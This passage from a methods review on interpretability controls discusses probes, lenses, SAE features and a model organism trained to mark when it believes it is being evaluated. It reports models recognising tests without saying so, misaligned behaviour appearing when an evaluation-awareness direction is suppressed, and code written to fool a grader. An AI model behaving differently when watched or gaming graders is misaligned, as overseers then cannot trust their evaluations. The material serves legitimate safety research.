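The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy, and the researcher trains φ to maximize it. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

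Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a perfect alignment map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
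4. The network has enough layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Each activation corresponds to only one input, so a complicated enough map can determine which inputs the swapped parts came from and select an activation that gives the required output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs.

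The fifth assumption also excludes untrained networks, since they cannot solve the task, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. With a nonlinear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% or nearly 100%. The map could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

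In a second task, a small network received four vectors and had to judge whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. The most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy on a random version of this network, against about 50% for guessing. On the trained network, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest where the network stores intermediate results. With a nonlinear map, this difference disappeared.

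The IOI maps worked on held-out sentences that reused names from the training sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on different names. A probe that memorises words has the same weakness, so testing on new names is a useful check. The check also needs a positive control, which is a network known to implement the algorithm. If a map failed on new names there too, the failure would not distinguish a real match from a false one.

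Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, because a network may store a variable nonlinearly, and these maps would miss it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even they may add something the network lacks. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

Researchers can at least measure how much of the score comes from the map. Aryaman Arora and colleagues have applied Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure to this kind of study. Researchers can also train the same map on untrained copies of the network and report the difference in accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter model, the difference would be close to zero with the eight-layer map and large with the linear one.

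## Text-only rivals, counterexamples and models with a planted property

A flexible alignment map can score almost perfectly on a network that never learned the task. Researchers can also build such a rival deliberately, as an adversarial control. The simplest rival has access to everything except the network's internals. If a method uses activations to explain a model's answer, the rival uses only the prompt and the answer, and the researcher compares the two scores.

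When a method uses a language model to interpret activations, the comparison is fair only if the text-only rival is the same model with the same instructions and examples. Otherwise the method gets credit for what its interpreter could have guessed from the text.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on behaviour that nobody had planted. They first built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find suitable cases. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, with most prompts taken from real conversations, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. Another agent then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 responses.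 The function's parameters were called "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

These experiments supply the answers for a prediction task. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimates the probability that the claim is true. True claims come from edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent chose to test them.

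Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- An SAE lists the most active features, each with a short description.

The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

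| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the conversation alone. Against the 0.5 expected by chance, the 0.808 with the NLA would have looked like a success. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and the number of positions the tools could read. With Opus, the difference from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

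The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones. The NLA mostly made the predictor less likely to predict an effect, without making it better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

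Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their outputs rarely connect cause and effect. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's outputs explicitly described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the conversation already showed. Adding them to predictions made from the conversation raised AUROC by only 0.001.

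Some of the NLA's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma once requested data for the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Its prediction without the descriptions had been correct.

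These results don't show that activations lack the information. The predictors could not change the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. Nobody knows the highest score possible without running that experiment, and the study includes no predictor that clearly beats the conversation-only baseline. Even models trained on thousands of these investigations to predict their own behaviour only came within 0.03 of that baseline. A positive control could insert a true statement of the cause into the tool's output for some claims, which would show how much useful information the comparison can detect.

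### Hypotheses and system cards

One defence of such tools is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published case studies of the NLA. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The models' training data predated the case studies, so they could not have memorised the answers. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally hinted at them.

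Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In a summary of the study for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in these cards don't compare the tools with a reader who sees only the transcript. It is therefore usually impossible to tell how much the tools added. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive evidence only.

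They also give two reasons why the tools might do better in system cards than in their test. The behaviours in system cards tend to be more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and may have clearer internal representations. Investigators can also concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific. Both reasons are plausible but need testing against a text-only rival.

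### Counterexamples to "reasoning features"

Researchers can also test a feature's label by looking for texts where the label and the activation disagree. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, did this for SAE features that supposedly detect reasoning. Earlier studies had found such features by comparing activations on worked solutions and ordinary text. But worked solutions contain words such as "wait" and "let" more often, so a feature that detects only those words would pass the comparison.

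Ma and colleagues used the same comparison to pick 100 candidate features in each of 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each candidate, they found the words and phrases that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They measured the response with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded.

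These percentages include shifts as small as d = 0.2, and Ma and colleagues classified each candidate by its strongest response to several ways of inserting the words. Only 23% to 66% of the candidates had a large response, which they define as a d of at least 0.8. They scored each text by the feature's highest activation at any position, so a single inserted word could raise the score. A useful null control would insert the same number of unrelated words, because interrupting a sentence might itself raise the activation.

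Across the 14 combinations, 364 candidates did not respond to the inserted words. Ma and colleagues took at most 20 from each combination, 248 in all, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples:

1. Gemini reads the feature's strongest words and examples, then proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes text that fits the proposed pattern but contains no reasoning, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. This counts as a false positive if the activation exceeds half of the highest activation on the original reasoning examples.
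3. It paraphrases the reasoning examples while keeping their logic. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation is below 5% of that highest value.
4. It repeats the search for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it has three counterexamples of each kind.

Gemini then classified the 248 features using all the evidence. It labeled none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

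The result is good evidence that these features are poor detectors of reasoning in general. It is weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning features, because a search that tries again after each failure might find counterexamples to almost any label. A positive control would be a feature with a well-established meaning, such as one for French text. It should stay active when Gemini paraphrases a French passage in French and stay inactive on English text. If the search rejected that feature too, its rejection of every candidate reasoning feature would be little evidence that SAEs contain none.

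Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might favour verbal cues. SAE training often penalises the total size of the active features, which removes small components more easily than large ones. In an idealised version with perpendicular feature directions, a penalty of strength λ reduces each component c to

max(|c| − λ/2, 0),

keeping its sign. Suppose that a cue such as "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 directions. The two parts have the same overall length. With λ = 0.3, the cue keeps 0.85 and the other 100 components all become zero. This is a simplified model and not a description of how real SAEs train, but it shows how a feature could separate reasoning from ordinary text by detecting only the cue. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning might also be spread across many features, which their tests of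 single features would miss.

### A model that marks when it thinks it is being tested

Counterexamples are easier to interpret when researchers know the truth about a model, which they can arrange by training it to have a particular hidden property. Such a model is called a "model organism". Cases where the property is present serve as positive controls, similar cases where it is absent serve as negative controls, and a good method should distinguish between them.

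Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model with a planted property to study whether methods can detect that a model thinks it is being tested. Developers usually look for this in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute results on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% of the time compared with 12.5%), but it mentioned being tested without prompting less often (2.3% compared with 11.0%).

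Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol but leave most mentions of evaluation out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol therefore gives each prompt a label.

The label mostly followed the model's beliefs about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, in 94.3% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation, and in none when it stated that it was not. But without such a statement, the model responded mainly to the format of test questions, and it used the symbol 99.7% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The label is therefore better at marking questions that look like exam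 questions than at marking users who are checking whether the model behaves.

The team then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They fitted all the methods to the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. For the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, they compared the total probability of words such as "evaluation", "exam" and "benchmark" with that of words such as "deployment", "customer" and "user". Some versions subtracted a control group of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "bicycle", to remove any general change in the probability the lens gave to ordinary words. The team averaged the results over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from earlier work so that the labels could not influence the choice.

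The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method, measured just before the model began to reason. The best lens version subtracted the score for deployment words from the score for evaluation words.

| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
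| EvalAwareBench, requests with added signs of testing | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, requests with hints of a test environment | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", is enough to predict the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A rival that read only this word would therefore beat every method in the table. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.657 for the lens, 0.527 for the probe and 0.562 for the oracle. A language model that read only the prompts would be a useful rival on the other three sets, particularly WildChat, where some users were probably testing the model with jailbreaks.

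The lens's median of 0.717 is also biased upward. Donnelly and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, but they tried 22 versions of the lens at 11 positions and chose the best using the same prompts they scored it on. A version based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", which Gurnee and colleagues had used, reached only 0.531 at the same position.

The team ran a null control for the probes with 12 neutral directions, choosing the layer the same way as for the real probes. At the position in the table, the median 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. Twelve directions are too few for a strong test, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or about 0.08. The lens needs its own null control, such as random groups of words put through the same search.

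The activation oracle shows why a control should get the same choice of settings as the method. The oracle's best version scored 0.632, and the same version scored 0.362 with its special training switched off. When Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of the same 18 versions for the untrained oracle, it scored 0.580. Most of the apparent gain from training came from choosing the best version for the trained oracle but not for the untrained one.

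### What a method's silence is worth

None of these methods reliably predicted the symbol. The team had a label for each prompt, so this failure is evidence about the methods. When the same methods find nothing in an ordinary model, the strength of that evidence depends on how often they detect the property in positive controls.

Suppose that a researcher thinks a model is as likely as not to have a hidden goal, and that the method gives a false alarm on 5% of models without one. (The figures are invented.) If it detects 90% of planted goals, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 50% to

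0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%.

If the method detects only 30% of planted goals, the same negative result lowers the probability that the model has the goal to 42%. The researcher cannot know which figure applies without testing the method on models that have the goal.

An easy positive control also helps, because a method can fail for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. In the study of evaluation awareness, the later training might have changed the activations so much that readouts fitted to the original model no longer worked. A researcher could check this with system prompts that state outright whether the model is being evaluated. If a readout failed even on these prompts, it would be broken for this model. The harder test would still be necessary after a pass, because the readout might only be detecting the words in the system prompt.

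The model may also use information that a readout does not capture. One of the probe directions came from pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". As a probe, it did no better than chance, with a median of 0.485. But adding the direction to the activations raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. Adding random directions of the same length would show how specific this effect is.

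### Are planted properties too easy to find?

A method that finds planted properties may still miss natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues make this argument to explain why the tools in their study had succeeded in earlier tests on specially trained models. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave content in its activations that is unrelated to the current prompt. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a secret word, and recovered the word by looking for active concepts absent from the conversation. This strategy doesn't work when the cause of the behaviour is part of the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name.

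*The Model Organism Lottery* tested the objection by planting the same quirks in different ways. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The study trained 61 small models and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might have been easier to find in some models because it was stronger in them.

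The study also used a text-only rival, a language model that did not know the quirk and tried to guess it from the models' ordinary answers. The guesses were usually poor, but some of the submarine models revealed the quirk in their answers, so the study excluded those models from its main results. For the remaining models, success in reading the activations was less likely to come from the text alone.

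How easily four methods could read a quirk depended strongly on the model's training, as well as on the quirk and the type of model. Mixing examples of the quirk into a normal stage of training often made it harder to read than training on the quirk separately. It was generally much harder to read in a further set of models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the differences may differ in larger ones.

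The results support the objection to the usual kind of planted model, but they also suggest that researchers can address it by planting the same property in several ways, including ways that make it hard to read, and reporting the detection rate for each. The objection is also weaker when a method fails than when it succeeds. Donnelly and colleagues describe their test as easy in several respects, since the model relied on conspicuous cues, yet the methods they tested were still unreliable.

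## Where the controls disagree, and how to combine them in one study

Each control rules out only some explanations of a good score, so a finding can pass one control and fail another. The table compares the main controls.

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it supports if the real result is clearly better | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled over all examples | Activations and label frequencies | Every link between activations and labels | The score is not due to luck or searching | Clues in the inputs that give the label away |
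| One random label per word | Activations and a consistent label for each word | The meaning of the labels | The probe learns the real labels more easily than arbitrary ones | Whether a gap comes from the probe or the network |
| Real labels shuffled within each word | Each word's label frequencies | The link between label and context | The activations carry information from the context | Clues that lie in several words together |
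| Untrained network | Inputs, labels and architecture | Everything learned in training | Training changed the score | Properties that random networks also preserve |
| Random blocks with trained word vectors | The above, plus what the word vectors store | What the other layers learned | The trained layers matter | Information that the random blocks lose, which exaggerates the gap |
| Matched random directions | The network and the size of the change | The choice of direction | This direction matters more than similar ones | Other directions that would do just as well |
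| Random circuits of equal size | The number of components | The choice of components | This circuit does better than most | A second circuit that works equally well |
| Text-only rival | Inputs and labels | All access to activations | The activations add something to the text | Content that the model represents but the text also reveals |
| Planted property | The method | Doubt about the right answer | A negative result from this method is informative | Whether natural properties are as easy to find |

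### When two controls give different answers

A probe can score higher on the real labels than on any shuffle of them and still do no better than probes on untrained networks. Similarly, the sentiment probes on BERT beat guessing but did no better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. The two results are compatible because shuffling tests whether the label can be read from the network at all, while the comparison with untrained networks tests whether training made it easier to read.

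The opposite conflict is also possible. In a hypothetical example, a probe's accuracy is 90% on the trained network and 80% on an untrained one, while its accuracy on random word labels is 85% and 75%, respectively. The probe beats the untrained-model control by 10 points, but its selectivity is 5 points on both networks because accuracy on the random labels also rose by 10 points. The gain from training could come entirely from words becoming easier to recognise, which makes their labels easier to memorise.

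A lens may beat random directions but do no better than a reader who sees only the text. Its output then isn't arbitrary, but it is no evidence of anything beyond the prompt. The model may still represent the concept, since a concept can be both present in the activations and obvious from the text. To test whether it does, a researcher needs prompts on which the text is misleading. If the text-only reader names the hidden concept on 150 of 200 prompts, the other 50 are the useful ones. However, selecting the prompts this reader got wrong favours the lens, because any other reader with different weaknesses would get some of them right. The researcher should therefore compare the lens on those 50 prompts with a second text-only reader that wasn't used to select them.

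Sometimes a probe can read a property along a direction, but deleting the direction has no effect on the model's output. The model may still use the property. *Position* (2026), which argues that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, notes that a null effect can reflect a representation spread over many directions. Jiang's experiments showed this, since a new probe could usually still read the property after the deletion. If a new probe fails and the output still doesn't change, there is stronger evidence that the model doesn't need the property, provided that the same intervention changes the output for a property the model is known to use. Conversely, Donnelly and colleagues found a direction that was useless as a probe but strongly changed how often their model produced its symbol.

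The controls can also all agree and still be wrong, because they usually share a metric. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary audit of a study on a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study copied activations from normal prompts into corrupted ones and counted a component as important if this raised the probability of the answer "urgent". The auditors found nothing wrong with the baselines or the corrupted prompts, and they reproduced the main results. But when they measured "urgent" relative to "non-urgent", several components had no effect or a negative one.

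Suppose copying an activation raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.2 to 0.4. The difference between their scores before softmax then falls from ln(0.2/0.2) = 0 to ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.29. If random components never raise the probability of "urgent" this much, the real component would pass a null control on that probability, even though it shifts the model toward "non-urgent".

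### A complete design with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a language model represents whether a statement is true. The figures in this design are invented.

The researcher collects 3,000 short statements, such as "Osaka is a city in Japan", half of them true. She trains the probe on 1,600 of them, uses 400 to choose the layer, and keeps 1,000 for the final test. No subject appears in more than one group, so the probe can't succeed by memorising facts about Osaka. The model has 32 layers, and the researcher stores each layer's activation at the end of each statement.

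The probe is linear, and its score is accuracy. The lens is the logit lens, which scores each statement by the average score of "true" and "correct" minus that of "false" and "wrong". The researcher uses AUROC to measure how well these scores separate the statements. The lens needs no training, so the researcher uses labels only to choose its layer.

| Test | Probe accuracy | Lens AUROC |
|---|---|---|
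| Real result | 86% | 0.71 |
| Chance | 50% | 0.50 |
| Labels shuffled over all statements, 100 draws | Mean 50%, highest 54% | Mean 0.50, highest 0.55 |
| Labels shuffled among statements with the same last word, 100 draws | Mean 61%, highest 65% | Mean 0.56, highest 0.60 |
| Untrained network, 20 draws | Mean 66%, highest 69% | Not informative |
| Random blocks with trained word vectors, 20 draws | Mean 71%, highest 74% | Mean 0.53, highest 0.60 |
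| Text-only rival | 76% | 0.75 |
| Random directions, 100 draws | Not used | Mean 0.58, three at 0.71 or above |

The text-only rival for the probe is a classifier that uses the words, the length of the statement, and how common its word sequences are in a large body of text. A modern language model would be a poor choice, even though it might score 99%, because an adversarial control has to lack the claimed property and such a model may well represent truth itself. The rival for the lens uses only how common the word sequences are, because a classifier trained on 1,600 labels would have an unfair advantage over a lens that had no training.

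The researcher leaves two cells blank. One is for the lens on a fully untrained network, where the output vectors of "true" and "false" are random, so the lens would fail whatever the trained model represents. The other is for the probe compared with random directions. Training the probe involves using the labels to search for a direction, so probes trained on shuffled labels are a better comparison because they involve the same search.

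The probe scores 36 points above chance. Shuffling the labels rules out luck as the explanation. Shuffling them only among statements that share a last word shows that a probe could gain about 11 points just from knowing which last words tend to end true statements. The text-only baseline accounts for all but 10 of the 36 points.

To see how certain those 10 points are, the researcher compares the two classifiers statement by statement. The probe alone is right on 170 of the 1,000 test statements, and the rival alone is right on 70. The difference is 100 statements, with a standard error of

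√(170 + 70 − 100² / 1,000) ≈ 15.2.

The 95% interval is therefore about 7 to 13 points if the statements are independent. If several statements share a subject, the researcher should instead resample whole subjects with replacement and recompute the difference each time.

The lens has a p-value of 4/101, or about 0.04, against random directions. But the baseline that uses only how common the wording is scores 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the lens. The lens result could come from a tendency to favour "true" after familiar phrases, so it adds little support to the claim.

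The strongest claim these figures support is something like this: "A probe at layer 18 told true statements from false ones in this dataset with 86% accuracy, compared with 76% from the text alone and 71% from networks with random blocks. Training made the statements easier to tell apart at this layer than the wording cues we tested can explain."

The figures don't establish that the model represents truth, because the probe may instead detect whether people commonly believe a statement, which would give nearly the same labels. The researcher could distinguish the two by testing the probe on popular misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The figures also provide no evidence that the model uses the information, because the researcher changed no activations.

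A study that runs several controls does not need to correct for multiple comparisons if its claim depends on beating all of them. If one of the null hypotheses is true, the probability of beating that null at the 0.05 level is at most 5%, so the probability of beating all of them is also at most 5%. Running several controls and reporting only the one that the finding beats raises the false positive rate. If five null hypotheses were all true and the tests were independent, the probability of beating at least one would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

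### The order of the controls, and what they cost

The researcher should start with the controls that are cheap and that would change the most if they failed:

1. The text-only rival needs no access to the network. If it had scored 86%, the researcher would have had to rebuild the dataset, and any work already done on the activations would have been wasted.
2. The shuffled labels reuse the stored activations. With 4,096 numbers per activation at two bytes each, 3,000 statements and 32 layers take up about 0.8 gigabytes. The two kinds of shuffle need 200 repetitions of the probe training, but no further runs of the language model.
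3. The random directions for the lens also reuse the stored activations and need no training at all.
4. The untrained networks need new activations. Twenty networks of each kind, with 3,000 statements each, come to 120,000 short runs.
5. Interventions need a separate run for every statement and direction. Testing one direction and 20 random ones on 1,000 statements takes 21,000 runs.
6. Planted properties cost the most, because someone has to train the models.

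*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also treats the extra computation as a weak excuse for leaving out null controls, partly because even 20 draws can give a p-value below 0.05. With 20 draws, a single null score that equals or exceeds the real one raises the p-value to at least 2/21, or about 0.095, so a researcher who planned 20 draws can stop at the first one that does so. But adding draws after a failure until the p-value falls below 0.05 would invalidate the test.

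Twenty draws give only a rough estimate of the spread of the null scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from 20 of them has a typical error of about 16%. That is good enough when the real score is 10 standard deviations from the null mean, but not when it is near the edge of the null distribution.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what assumptions it relies on, how uncertain it is, and which alternative explanations remain. It also recommends reporting all the circuits or features that fit the evidence equally well, instead of choosing one. The paper puts these recommendations in formal notation, but doesn't require every author to use it.

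For the study of true statements, a short report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Descriptive. Training made truth easier to read at layer 18. No claim about use |
| Main null and reason | Random blocks with trained word vectors, because the claim is about what the trained layers add |
| Number of draws | 20, fixed in advance |
| Spread | Mean 71%, standard deviation 1.5 points, highest 74% |
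| Increment | 15 points over the random blocks, 10 over the text-only rival |
| Choices made after seeing data | Layer chosen from 32 on separate statements. Three lists of lens words tried on the test statements, and the best one reported |
| Remaining alternatives | Common belief instead of truth, and wording cues that the rival missed |

The entry on choices can change the result. If the researcher tried three word lists on the test statements and kept the best, each random direction should also be given its best score across the three lists. The lens's result, with a p-value of 0.04, would probably no longer be significant.

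Lan and colleagues add that researchers should fix their metrics and tests in advance, include negative cases, and publish results in a structured form that lets auditors recompute the statistics. One precedent they cite is MIAME, a standard for the minimum information biologists report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Interpretability has no equivalent in general use. The audit in *Position* of 10 papers, extended to 30, found no dedicated sections on the assumptions behind causal claims. The first 10 were chosen deliberately and the extension relied on abstracts and metadata, so the audit can't show how common the omission is across the field.

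### How much testing is enough

New methods still need these tests to show that they are better than the old ones, although some researchers expect better methods to make the tests unnecessary. Guided Backpropagation's failure, for example, showed up only when researchers tested it with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates current methods, including SAEs, probing, attention and concept bottleneck models (networks that make predictions through named concepts), on whether their findings are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It judges that none of the four meets all three standards.

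Testing whether a finding is useful in practice is a more serious alternative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argues that researchers easily fool themselves and should measure progress on objective tasks related to their real goal. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with few active features. In hindsight, the team says it learned far more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE features to outperform other probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

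The post's main example of a useful result comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. After researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Many null controls are unnecessary if the claim is only that a tool is useful. But Lan and colleagues point out that someone still has to define what working well means, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a practical benchmark without a null can also produce false findings. In the Sonnet example, the natural null is a set of random directions of the same length. If they raised the rate just as much, the 8% would show that disturbing the model makes it behave worse, not that awareness of the test had been hiding the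 behaviour. The two camps may disagree less than they appear to, because the DeepMind team also advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting first and to design new ones only once those baselines have failed, and a strong simple baseline serves much the same purpose as an adversarial control.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend exploratory work without formal tests. They argue that a young field does not yet know which hypotheses to compare, and that measuring a metric carefully is worthless if it doesn't track the property of interest. A change to their sparse autoencoder training looked promising in summary statistics until they inspected the features. They look instead for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. For example, Robert Hooke needed no p-value when he saw cells under a microscope,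 and would still have needed none if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

This is a good argument about noise, but noise is only part of the problem. Olah and Jermyn accept that some saliency maps look highly structured because they copy the structure of the image, and that other evidence is then necessary. The same worry applies to SAE features, because text has plenty of structure that a random network preserves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, which seems right as long as the exemption ends when someone cites the finding as evidence. Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that it is too early for standards by arguing that early drafts would at least reveal where researchers disagree. They want minimal guidelines that remain open to revision, not a checklist that certifies a study as correct.

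The hardest objection is that researchers who can choose their null can choose a weak one. They also have many metrics to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations of AI models, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and found no standard protocol. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework does not stop researchers from setting up a study to favour a particular explanation. It only requires them to report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

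Reporting a null in full helps only if readers can recognise a weak one. In the study of true statements, a researcher could have reported only the shuffled-label control, with full details, and claimed an effect of 36 points. Choosing the null before seeing the results would prevent some of this, but not if the researcher chooses a weak one. A better safeguard is to publish the stored activations along with the labels and the text. Anyone who doubted the result could then run a stricter shuffle or build a stronger text-only baseline without access to the model.
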